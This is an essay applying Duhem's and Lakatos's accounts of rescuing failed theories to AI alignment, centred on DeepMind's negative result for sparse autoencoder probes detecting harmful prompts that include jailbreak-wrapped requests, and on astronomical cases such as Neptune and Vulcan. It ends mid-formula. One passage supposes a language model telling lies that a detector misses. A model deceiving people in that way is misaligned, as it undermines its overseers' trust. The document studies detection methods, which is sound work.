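# Progressive and degenerating research programmes as a test of rebuttals in AI alignment

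## Why can a failed experiment not settle an alignment dispute by itself?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and to find ways of checking that they do. Much of this work happens within agendas, lines of research that each grow out of one central idea, for instance that people can learn to read a model's internal activity, or that two AI systems arguing against each other will expose each other's errors. Testing the idea may produce a negative result, meaning that a method did not do what its proponents expected, or did no better than a simple alternative. A proponent may then offer a rebuttal, which keeps the central idea and blames something else, such as the data, the settings or the choice of task. Many rebuttals turn out to be right, but others only protect the idea, and it can be hard to tell which kind a rebuttal is when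 it is first offered.

A well-documented case comes from interpretability, the branch of alignment research that studies what goes on inside a model. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that a method it had invested heavily in had performed worse than a much simpler one, and that the team would give the method less priority.

The case needs some vocabulary. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples, so that a high score means (say) "this request is harmful". A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite the activations as a few active "features" that people can try to interpret. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give one common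 recipe. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a list of features $z$, a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from $z$, and training makes this quantity small:

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second pushes most features to zero. $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose before training starts. Steering means pushing a model's output in a chosen direction, often by altering its activations. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into all its responses. A baseline is a simpler or older method that researchers compare a new one against.

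### The DeepMind experiment

SAE features often look like recognisable concepts ("Arabic text" is an early example), and many researchers hoped that they were the concepts the model itself uses. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts, a gap that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes as a critical challenge. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested it indirectly in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if SAEs find something real, they should help with a practical task. They chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompts the detector had not been trained on.

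The researchers had reason to expect the SAE probe to do better. A linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can easily pick up patterns that happen to accompany harm in the training data. A probe limited to a handful of SAE features has fewer ways to do this. If those features represent real concepts like danger or violence, the probe should rely on them and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

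The team read the layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Harmful prompts came from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, which wrap a prompt in text meant to get a model past its refusals. They also added instructions that leave a harmful text in place but make the request innocent, for example by asking how many words the text contains. They held back two jailbreaks and two innocent transformations for the out-of-distribution test, which also used different datasets. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the out-of-distribution set 3,850.

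The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The plain linear probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about twenty features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. One possible reason is that the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ lost information that mattered mostly out of distribution. When the researchers trained a linear probe on $\hat{x}$ instead of on $x$, performance dropped by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 with an SAE adapted to chat).

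The team then deprioritised fundamental SAE research. Smith and colleagues call the probing result disheartening but insufficient by itself for a change of course. They also cite other groups' failures with SAEs on probing, steering and unlearning (making a model lose chosen knowledge), and how few clear successes anyone had found. They still expected SAEs to be useful for some things.

### What else had to be true

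If the central claim is that SAEs find the model's own concepts, it implies nothing about AUROC by itself. To predict that SAE probes would win on unfamiliar prompts, the team also needed several auxiliary hypotheses, which are the extra assumptions required to derive a testable prediction from the central claim.

The experiment depended on the SAEs being well trained, and the team suspected that they were not. The original SAEs had learned from general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own chat replies, while the task was about chat. So the researchers trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and, separately, trained the old ones further on it. Both helped, and the further training closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Other variations made no clear difference. Poor training therefore explained at least part of the gap, but it is still unclear how much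 of the rest a better method would close.

Synthetic data offers one way to find out, since researchers who plant the true features know the right answer. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this and reports that linear probes reach 0.974 on F1, a score that counts both misses and false alarms, against roughly 0.88 for the best SAE. Noisy measurement on real models therefore cannot fully explain the SAEs' shortfall, which the paper attributes to current SAE designs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points more specifically to the encoder. On its synthetic tasks, methods that work out a new sparse description for each input succeed almost perfectly on new combinations of concepts, while SAEs, which use one trained encoder for all inputs, level off. If that result carries over to language models, the problem is the encoder, and the idea of sparse concepts remains viable. Whether it does is very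 uncertain, because synthetic data contain sparse features by construction.

The team also had to read the model in the right place and have enough examples. Neither seems likely to explain the failure. Layer 20 gave the most reliable performance, and taking the strongest signal anywhere in the prompt worked about as well as reading one fixed position at the end of the user's turn. The linear probes, and the SAE probes with enough features, classified new prompts like those they were trained on almost perfectly, and a shortage of examples should have hurt performance there first.

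A fair baseline is a subtler requirement. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the two datasets seemed to fire on question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such artefacts and then trained the linear probe on the cleaned data. Smith and colleagues concede that this tilts the comparison slightly against SAEs, though they think they could have found the artefacts by other means given more time. A weak baseline can also tilt the comparison in favour of SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers who ran a parallel study and had wanted SAEs to win recall being "initially tricked" by promising SAE results, which disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

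The most doubtful assumption was that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, and that a probe restricted to few concepts would generalise better than one with access to everything. The second part is not really a claim about SAEs. Smith and colleagues admit that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. Harmful intent may be a fuzzy notion that depends on who does the labelling, although it is then odd that the linear probe did so well. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or it may have represented the accidental patterns as faithfully as the real ones, in which case nothing would make a sparse probe favour the real ones. Smith and colleagues guessed that a mixture of these explanations was right.

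Peng and colleagues turn the doubt about the task into a general rebuttal. They argue that the experiments with negative results all required SAEs to act on a concept that the researcher can name beforehand, and many good tools exist for that. SAEs instead offer a list of concepts that nobody specified, which helps with questions like "what predicts engagement with news headlines?"

The result can depend even on how the test prompts are labelled. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes what looks like a similar experiment with the opposite outcome, in which the ordinary linear probe overfitted. But the probe in that study was meant to track the model's refusals, so it was supposed to classify a harmful prompt as harmless if the model didn't refuse it. DeepMind labelled harmful prompts "harmful" whether or not the model refused. A probe that flags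 every successful jailbreak therefore gets nearly full marks in DeepMind's experiment but counts as a failure in the other.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 can also perform poorly on other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts and found that they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful. It also found that a decision threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another. AUROC cannot reveal this problem because it measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, without using a threshold.

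### What the failure refutes

Write $C$ for the central claim, $A_1$ to $A_5$ for the assumptions about training, place, data, baseline and task, and $O$ for the predicted win. The argument then has this form:

$$(C \land A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3 \land A_4 \land A_5) \rightarrow O, \qquad \lnot O$$

$$\therefore\ \lnot(C \land A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3 \land A_4 \land A_5)$$

It follows that at least one of the six statements is false. The six statements can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all six are true. $C$ is true in 31 of the remaining 63. These are counts of possibilities, not probabilities. Some combinations are far more believable than others, and deciding sensibly how much to doubt each statement takes more than logic.

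The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century, and the difficulty of deciding which assumption to blame is now called the Duhem problem. Duhem (1954), in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a translated extract from his book, uses a famous test of the nature of light. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light moves faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault's measurements showed that it moves more slowly. Many took this as a refutation of the particle theory. Duhem replied that the derivation also used assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that physicists who cared enough could have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's result. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness lies from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch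 apart and examine each wheel.

Machine learning researchers are a little closer to the watchmaker. They can retrain an SAE, move the probe or swap the dataset while holding the rest fixed, and the DeepMind team did a good deal of this. But they cannot test the central claim by itself. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) come about as close as anyone in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained further SAEs on the features of an SAE and found that a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This counts against the view that SAE features are the basic units of a model's thought, but it is compatible with the weaker view that they are among its concepts.

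Duhem's thesis has limits. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, observes that some hypotheses can be tested more or less alone. For example, Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses is false if enough observed positions of a planet lie off the ellipse. Narrow claims in alignment can be tested in the same way. The claim "These SAE probes beat a linear probe on these 3,850 prompts" is wrong, and no one disputes that it is wrong. Disputes arise over the broad claims that make an agenda worth pursuing.

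The philosopher W. V. O. Quine took the idea much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that our beliefs meet experience only as a whole, and that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of the others. For example, we could dismiss a contrary observation as a hallucination, or amend the laws of logic. Gillies finds this less plausible than Duhem's version, since an astronomer calculating an orbit relies on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees collect nectar. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's view does not even imply that one can always rescue a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the philosopher Larry Laudan's objection that Quine's claim may hold for what people can possibly believe, but nobody has shown that it is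 always reasonable to keep a belief. A follower of Quine can answer that we can revise our standards of reasonableness too, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Disputes about alignment can be resolved without settling Quine's thesis. Nobody defends sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by revising logic; the assumptions in question are a few ordinary ones about training, data and tasks. Quine's thesis would also apply equally to good and bad rebuttals, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. Duhem's more modest claim is only that logic can't identify which assumption is false, and other evidence still might. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Honenberger and Dietrich, 2020) surveys the solutions philosophers have offered and concludes that each relies on extra information about the system under test.

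Duhem's answer was "good sense". Logic permits a physicist to keep repairing a failing theory, propping up its "worm-eaten columns", but Duhem thought that at some point this becomes childish. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had long defended the particle theory of light with one correction after another, gave it up after Foucault's measurement, although nothing strictly compelled him to. But there are no rules for applying good sense, and people who disagree each believe they have it. Gillies treats Duhem's answer as the start of a problem and notes that Duhem himself rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity.

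Good sense has not produced agreement about SAEs either. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) counts the DeepMind result among the failures of the whole attempt to reverse-engineer models, and advises planning as if that attempt will fail. Peng and colleagues keep SAEs and attribute the failure to the task. Smith and colleagues take a position between these two, and all three positions are compatible with the same numbers.

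A rule that researchers must drop an idea at its first failure would end such disputes. But the philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that this standard makes far too much of the history of science look irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. He let scientists protect a "hard core" of claims and judged them by what they did next. Still, a failed prediction always leaves other assumptions to blame, so a rebuttal that merely blames one of them is easy to make, and we need a way to decide which rebuttals deserve credit.

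## How did Lakatos tell a progressive programme from a degenerating one?

Lakatos was a Hungarian refugee who joined Karl Popper's department at the London School of Economics in 1960, and his account of good and bad ways to rescue a theory began as a revision of Popper's. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He therefore expected honest scientists to say in advance which results would make them give up a theory, and to give it up if those results occurred. He condemned ad hoc rescues of a refuted theory, in which scientists add an assumption solely to save it or reinterpret it so that the bad result no longer counts.

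Astronomers who followed this rule to the letter would have had to reject Copernicus's theory, published in 1543, that the earth goes round the sun. If the theory is true, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly against the more distant ones as the earth moves along its orbit, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody saw any shift for almost three centuries, because it was too small for any instrument before 1838 to detect. By then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, astronomers had long treated the sun-centred view as an established fact. They were right to keep the theory in spite of the failed prediction.

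Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, argued that all theories, including Copernicus's, are "born refuted", with known counterexamples from the start. If a counterexample were enough to eliminate a theory, we would have to eliminate all of science at once.

Popper also had a milder view, that a rescue is legitimate if the added assumption makes the theory rule out more than it did before. Lakatos attributed the two views to "Popper1" and "Popper2", and Popper objected to being divided in this way. Lakatos developed the milder view into a standard for judging rescues. He wanted something firmer than Duhem's appeals to simplicity and good sense, which he thought left too much to taste and fashion.

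### The core, the belt and the plan

Lakatos judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. Each theory in a programme alters the one before it to deal with some problem, and all of them share a hard core, the claims that the programme's scientists have agreed not to give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict what anyone will see in the night sky from these laws, an astronomer also needs auxiliary hypotheses about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how telescopes work. These hypotheses make up the protective belt. When a prediction fails, scientists in the programme change the belt, following a rule against blaming the hard core that Lakatos called the "negative heuristic".

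Lakatos used to illustrate this in lectures with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. The Newtonian keeps Newton's theory and proposes that a small unknown planet is pulling the first one off course. He calculates its mass and orbit and asks for a bigger telescope to look for it. If the telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the new planet, works out where the cloud must be, and has a satellite sent to detect it. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments.

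Lakatos considered the Newtonian's responses outstanding science, although a sceptic could call them a string of excuses, because each one predicted something new that other people could look for. Each new version had to predict more than the last, but observation only had to confirm some of the extra predictions "intermittently", not at every step.

A programme also needs a plan for what to do next, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this model out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both circle their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets and replaced the points with solid balls, a mathematical problem that delayed his *Principia* by more than a decade. After that he worked on spinning balls, the planets' pull on each other and planets that bulge.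 Theory prompted the early changes, and Newton started to look anxiously at the data only when he reached the planets' mutual attraction. He knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them. This is why Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, thought it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to test the first version of a young programme too sternly.

### Two kinds of progress

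Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, set out the standard itself. Write $K(T)$ for everything a theory $T$ implies about observations, and $K_u(T)$ for the part of it that no observation has contradicted. (The symbols are not his.) When $T_{n+1}$ replaces $T_n$, it should satisfy

$$K_u(T_n)\subseteq K(T_{n+1}), \qquad N = K(T_{n+1})\setminus K(T_n)\neq\varnothing$$

The new theory keeps whatever the old one got right and adds further predictions. The change from old to new is theoretically progressive if at least one of these predictions is novel, meaning that people did not already expect it. It is also empirically progressive if observation then confirms some of the novel predictions. Lakatos called a series of theories progressive if it makes both kinds of progress and degenerating if it does not. We can check for theoretical progress as soon as someone proposes the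 change, by working out what the new theory predicts. Empirical progress depends on experiments and "may take an indefinite time".

Niels Bohr's model of the atom, from 1913, made both kinds of progress while Bohr was defending it. The model implied which colours of light hydrogen gives off, and the astronomer Alfred Fowler had found spectral lines, apparently from hydrogen, that did not fit. Bohr replied that the lines came from helium. This sounds like an excuse, but it implied that the same lines would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen in it, and an experimenter named Evans found them there. Fowler accepted this and raised another difficulty, that the wavelengths were slightly off. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed for simplicity, when in fact the electron and the nucleus circle their common centre of gravity. The calculation should therefore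 replace the electron's mass $m_e$ with

$$m_e' = \frac{m_e}{1+m_e/m_n}$$

where $m_n$ is the mass of the nucleus. A helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus, so the correction is smaller for helium. The ratio between corresponding helium and hydrogen frequencies then comes to about 4.0016, where the simpler model gave exactly 4. Fowler conceded again. Newton had made the same correction for the sun and the planets, so any physicist could see that it was the natural next step.

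Bohr's programme eventually stopped being progressive. Lakatos says that by the mid-1920s the physicists working on it were mostly patching their formulas to fit results that others had found. Then a rival programme, wave mechanics, explained what Bohr's had explained and also predicted new facts.

### Three senses of ad hoc

People often call a change ad hoc if its only purpose is to remove a difficulty. The philosopher John Worrall observes that even the proposal that led to the discovery of Neptune was ad hoc in this sense, so the label alone is not an objection. Lakatos used the term for three more specific faults. To illustrate them, suppose a team has built a detector for lies told by a language model, and it misses many of the lies in a new test.

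Some changes only redescribe the failure and add no new content, as when Molière's doctors explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The invented team would do this if it replied that the statements the detector missed were not really lies, because a real lie is one that the detector flags.

Other changes have new content, but none of it turns out to be true. Lakatos's example is George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects shrink slightly as they move through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They made it to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Physicists tested FitzGerald's version and it failed, although Popper thought nobody could test the proposal independently and called it ad hoc for that reason. The invented team would be in the same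 position if it said that the detector needs a larger model to work, and the detector then missed just as many lies in larger models. Every reply has unconfirmed content at first, so this charge means little until other people have had time to test the reply.

A change can avoid both faults and still be poor. Someone could save a failed theory by attaching an unrelated prediction to it, such as one about next week's weather, that turns out to be right. Lakatos therefore also objected to changes that do not follow from the programme's positive heuristic, even when they produce confirmed predictions. For example, the invented team might find that lowering the threshold on medical questions fixes the misses and also works on new medical questions, even though the team's account of lying does not explain why medicine should be different.

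Some of the late patches to Bohr's programme had this third fault. One formula for the light from two-atom molecules contained the term $m^2$ and gave wrong results, so Bohr's followers replaced the term with $m(m+1)$. They had no reason for the change except that it fitted the data. Wave mechanics later explained why the new term was correct. An ad hoc change can therefore be true, but the programme earns no credit for it.

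The third sense is also the hardest to apply. Researchers rarely write down their programme's plan, and Lakatos allowed for "creative shifts" in which they revise it. Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle was not part of Bohr's original plan, but it explained known gaps in the spectra, reorganised the theory of the periodic table and led to new predictions, so Lakatos counted it as a success. A defender can describe almost any patch as a creative shift, but Pauli's case suggests checking how much the new assumption explains beyond the problem that prompted it.

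### What counts as a new fact

A prediction is novel, in Lakatos's original sense, if it was unlikely given what people already knew. He gave no credit to someone who had already seen many white swans for predicting another. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a programme gets no credit for a prediction that its rivals or common sense would also have made. Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight is the standard example of a successful novel prediction, because nobody had thought to look for the effect before.

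This definition was too strict for some of Lakatos's own favourite examples. Bohr's model implied a formula for the hydrogen lines that Johann Balmer had already found by fitting the data, so the model's most famous success did not count as predicting a novel fact. Lakatos replied that Balmer had found a pattern in the lines, whereas Bohr had made a claim about the energies of electrons in their orbits. He concluded that a reinterpreted fact should count as a new one, and that we should ignore "the insolent priority claims of amateur fact collectors". *On Novel Facts* describes this as watering down a very strong requirement. Lakatos later also accepted Elie Zahar's proposal that a known fact can count as novel if scientists did not design the programme to explain it.

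The softer standard is fairer to young programmes, which often start by explaining old facts in a new way, but it is also easier to abuse. Anyone defending a failed prediction can redescribe an old result in the programme's vocabulary and present it as a discovery. Bohr's redescription became credible because his model went on to predict further spectral lines correctly. Lakatos accepted that we may have to wait a long time to learn whether a fact was really new.

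### Does the standard forbid anything?

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and most persistent critic, objected that without a time limit the standard rules nothing out. If a programme has gone ten years without a confirmed novel prediction, its defenders can still say that the next success is close, and such people have sometimes been right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection as a dilemma. If researchers must leave a degenerating programme and funders must stop paying for it, the standard will end programmes that would have recovered, which is what Lakatos accused Popper of doing. If they may carry on as before, the standard is hard to distinguish from "anything goes".

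Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising people what to work on. He said people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit that it is degenerating and that staying is a risk. He insisted that the scores of the rival sides "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times". Feyerabend thought this was like a police force that may call people criminals but never arrest them. The encyclopedia entry finds no developed reply in Lakatos's letters to Feyerabend, only cheerful threats to take him to pieces, and treats the problem as still open.

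Feyerabend seems right that the standard doesn't determine when someone should abandon a programme. But someone who accepts it can't present an explanation made up after the event as a success, or keep quiet about failed predictions. Lakatos also noted that choosing between successive versions of the same programme is usually routine, because the later version often makes the same predictions as the earlier one and some better ones. Choosing between whole programmes can take decades.

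Lakatos's view of programmes that have no rival is less clear. He wrote that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", and that degeneration alone is not a sufficient reason to eliminate a programme. The only objective reason he gave for eliminating one was a rival that explains its past successes and goes on to predict more. Read strictly, this would oblige people to keep a hopeless theory until someone thinks of a better one, even though they could admit that they don't know. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos probably didn't mean this. He called Marxism degenerate because its bold predictions had failed and its defenders had explained every failure afterwards, and he seems to have thought it reasonable to give Marxism up even if there was no other theory of capitalism's future.

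Scientists can stop working on a programme without it having been eliminated. In the 1968 paper, Lakatos remarks that setbacks lead most scientists to shelve a programme and join others that offer "cheaper successes", and that only a naive follower of Popper would take this to mean that the programme has been objectively eliminated. The DeepMind team's decision to give SAEs less priority fits this description. A linear probe that detects harmful prompts better is a good reason to use linear probes for that job, but it isn't a rival account of what concepts a model uses, so it could not supersede the SAE programme in Lakatos's sense. The team could move to other work without the programme being superseded.

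Some programmes have recovered after most people gave up on them. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an exception, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. They spent decades improving purification methods, but in 1860 Jean Stas, who had worked on the problem himself, declared the idea unfounded. The samples were in fact mixtures. Chlorine contains two sorts of atom that differ in weight but behave identically in chemical reactions, so only physical methods can separate them. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but he also pointed out that the crucial step came from physicists in Ernest Rutherford's school, as a by-product of a different programme.

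A more embarrassing case for Lakatos concerns intelligence tests. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the programme attributing IQ differences between groups to their environments was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, a difference between groups that heredity could not explain. Lakatos's methodology allows for such reversals, so this does not refute it, but it does suggest that we should treat "degenerating" as a description of a programme's record so far and be cautious about using it as a forecast.

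Lakatos thought that science aims at truth, but his definitions of progress don't imply that a programme is closer to the truth when many of its surprising predictions are confirmed. He conceded that with enough ingenuity and some luck, people can defend a false theory "progressively" for a long time. He said we have to assume some principle of induction to treat this kind of success as even a weak sign of truth. Most scientists make this plausible assumption without noticing, but Lakatos had criticised Popper for lacking such a principle.

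### Questions to put to a single rebuttal

Lakatos meant his standard for series of theories, and he thought that calling a single theory scientific was a "category mistake". But he allowed one exception. As Lakatos explains in a footnote, we may call a single theory scientific if we mean that it improves on the theory before it. A rebuttal can be judged in the same limited way, as a step from the version of the agenda that failed to the version that its proponents now defend:

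- What does the new version predict that the old one did not?
- Would the agenda's critics, or anyone with ordinary knowledge of the field, have predicted the same thing?
- Does the new version still account for what the old one got right?
- Has anyone tested the new predictions, and did any of them hold up?
- Does the change follow from a plan that the agenda already had, or does it at least explain something besides this failure?

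Two replies to the DeepMind result differ in how well they meet Lakatos's standard. The first was that the SAEs' training data was to blame, which turned out to be partly right when the team retrained them on chat. It earns little credit, because even a critic of SAEs would expect a method to work better when its training data resemble the task. The second, from Peng and colleagues, is that SAEs are for discovering concepts that no one has specified in advance. This reply is bolder because it implies that SAEs should beat simpler methods at such discovery, which a critic would not expect. It also has some basis in the original plan, because SAEs learn without labels.

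Neither reply is enough to show whether the SAE programme is progressing or degenerating, because that depends on what happens over several rounds of criticism and reply. If SAEs win at discovery, the change of task will look like progress. If they lose and their proponents keep changing the task without confirming a surprising prediction, the programme will be degenerating, even if each reply sounded reasonable at the time.

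## What do Neptune, Vulcan and other rescues teach?

Lakatos imagined a Newtonian who explains one planet's odd path by proposing another planet that nobody has seen. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier did this twice. In 1846 he told observers where to look for a planet beyond Uranus, and they found Neptune. In 1859 he proposed a planet, or a group of small ones, inside the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers searched for almost fifty years, but no such planet or group exists.

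### Neptune: an unseen cause with a stated location

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found seventeen older sightings by people who had mistaken it for a star. No single orbit fit both the old and new observations. The error in Uranus's predicted position almost vanished around 1830, then grew larger than it had ever been.

Krajnović's *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) reviews the explanations astronomers tried for Uranus's departures from its predicted path. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables for Uranus, blamed the old observations, but new observations soon disagreed with his tables too. A single comet strike at about the time of Uranus's discovery could not explain an error that kept changing. Neither a heavy moon nor a resisting medium fitted the data. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the sun or that an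 unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law, and he worked backwards from the errors to the planet that would cause them. In June 1846 he published a position he thought was accurate to about 10°. On 31 August he published a better one and added that the planet should show a visible disc. His colleagues in Paris applauded but made little effort to look, so he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, and shortly after midnight they found one that the chart did not show. By the next night the object had moved. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude of 325°58′, and the true value was 326°57′.

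James Challis in Cambridge had been searching since July and had already recorded Neptune twice, on 4 and 12 August. He compared the two nights' lists only as far as the 39th star, and Neptune was the 49th. A failed search counts against a hypothesis only if the searcher would have noticed the object if it had been there.

Much of the rest of Le Verrier's prediction was wrong. He put Neptune at an average of 36 times the earth's distance from the sun, when it is at 30, and gave it about twice its actual mass. Benjamin Peirce of Harvard called the discovery a "happy accident". But Neptune's direct pull on Uranus depends on $m/r^2$, its mass divided by the square of the distance between the two planets, so a heavier planet farther away can have a similar effect. Peirce later worked out Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon and accepted that Neptune explained the errors in Uranus's predicted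 positions.

Pluto failed the same check. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) describes how small leftover errors in the orbit of Uranus led Percival Lowell to look for a "Planet X" of about seven earth masses. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found a new body near the expected place, but it was too faint and showed no disc. Astronomers now put its mass at about 0.002 earths, some 3,200 times too small. The errors in Uranus's orbit disappeared when astronomers corrected Neptune's mass by 0.5%, so no extra planet was needed to explain them.

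An alignment rebuttal resembles Le Verrier's if it attributes the failure to something nobody has looked at yet and specifies where to find it. For example, a defender of SAEs could say that the SAE in the DeepMind experiment missed a few harm-related features, which are in the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct, $x-\hat{x}$. Adding all of $x-\hat{x}$ back would prove nothing, because it would restore $x$. The defender would have to say in advance roughly how many features are missing, which prompts they respond to, and how much of the 0.048 loss on unfamiliar prompts they should recover. The amount matters because a search through $x-\hat{x}$ will probably turn up something related to harm. If that recovers only 0.002, it would be like Pluto, which was found in a search for a planet disturbing Uranus's orbit but was too small to be the cause.

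### Vulcan: an unseen cause that keeps moving

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, moves round over the centuries. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should turn the orbit by 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but the observed figure was 38 arcseconds higher. In 1882 Simon Newcomb confirmed the discrepancy and raised it to 43 arcseconds.

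Le Verrier again proposed an unseen mass. A small planet of mass $m_v$, well inside Mercury's orbit at distance $a_v$ from the sun, would cause extra turning of Mercury's orbit roughly proportional to $m_v a_v^2$. The discrepancy therefore fixed only this product, and a planet half as far from the sun would need four times the mass. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) reports that Le Verrier saw at once that a single planet would have to be about as heavy as Mercury, and that people should already have noticed anything so bright during an eclipse. He therefore preferred a ring of small bodies. He asked astronomers to watch for tiny spots crossing the sun, and his colleague Hervé Faye suggested searching during the eclipse of July 1860.

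A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote that he had seen such a spot in March 1859. Le Verrier went to question him, believed him, and calculated an orbit of just under twenty days. Within weeks the planet was named Vulcan. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, an extract from Thomas Levenson's 2015 book on the search, points out that Lescarbault's object was much too small to account for Mercury's motion. It also recounts many of the searches that followed.

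| Year | Search | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | Observers in Australia and India watch for a transit predicted for 29 March to 7 April | Nothing | An orbit based on so few sightings is unreliable |
| 1869 | Benjamin Gould takes 42 photographs of an eclipse | No planet, though the camera could record anything visible to the naked eye | A suitable arrangement of asteroids could escape the camera |
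| 1876 | Le Verrier predicts a transit for 2 or 3 October | Nothing | The orbit may be more steeply tilted |
| 1877 | Observers watch for a possible transit in March | Nothing | Le Verrier had already allowed that the next one might be five years away or more |
| 1878 | James Watson and Lewis Swift report strange objects near the eclipsed sun | Their positions disagree | Watson starts building an underground telescope to find Vulcan by daylight |

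Le Verrier died in September 1877, still believing in Vulcan. Sheehan and Misch follow the search to 1908, when an expedition from the Lick Observatory in California photographed an eclipse from a Pacific island. The plates showed 300 stars, including some far too faint for the naked eye, and the astronomers identified every one. The observatory's director, W. W. Campbell, then declared the search closed.

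Others had meanwhile tried changing Newton's law. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. For a nearly circular orbit, an exponent of $2+\delta$ turns the perihelion by an extra $\pi\delta$ radians on each revolution. Hall's exponent gives Mercury its extra 43 arcseconds a century. But the moon goes round the earth more than thirteen times a year, so its orbit would turn by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and astronomers knew that it does not. Two years later Hugo von Seeliger attributed Mercury's extra motion to clouds of dust around the sun, and Newcomb accepted this explanation.

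The real explanation was that Newton's theory was not quite right. In general relativity, the extra turning on each revolution is

$$\Delta\varpi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

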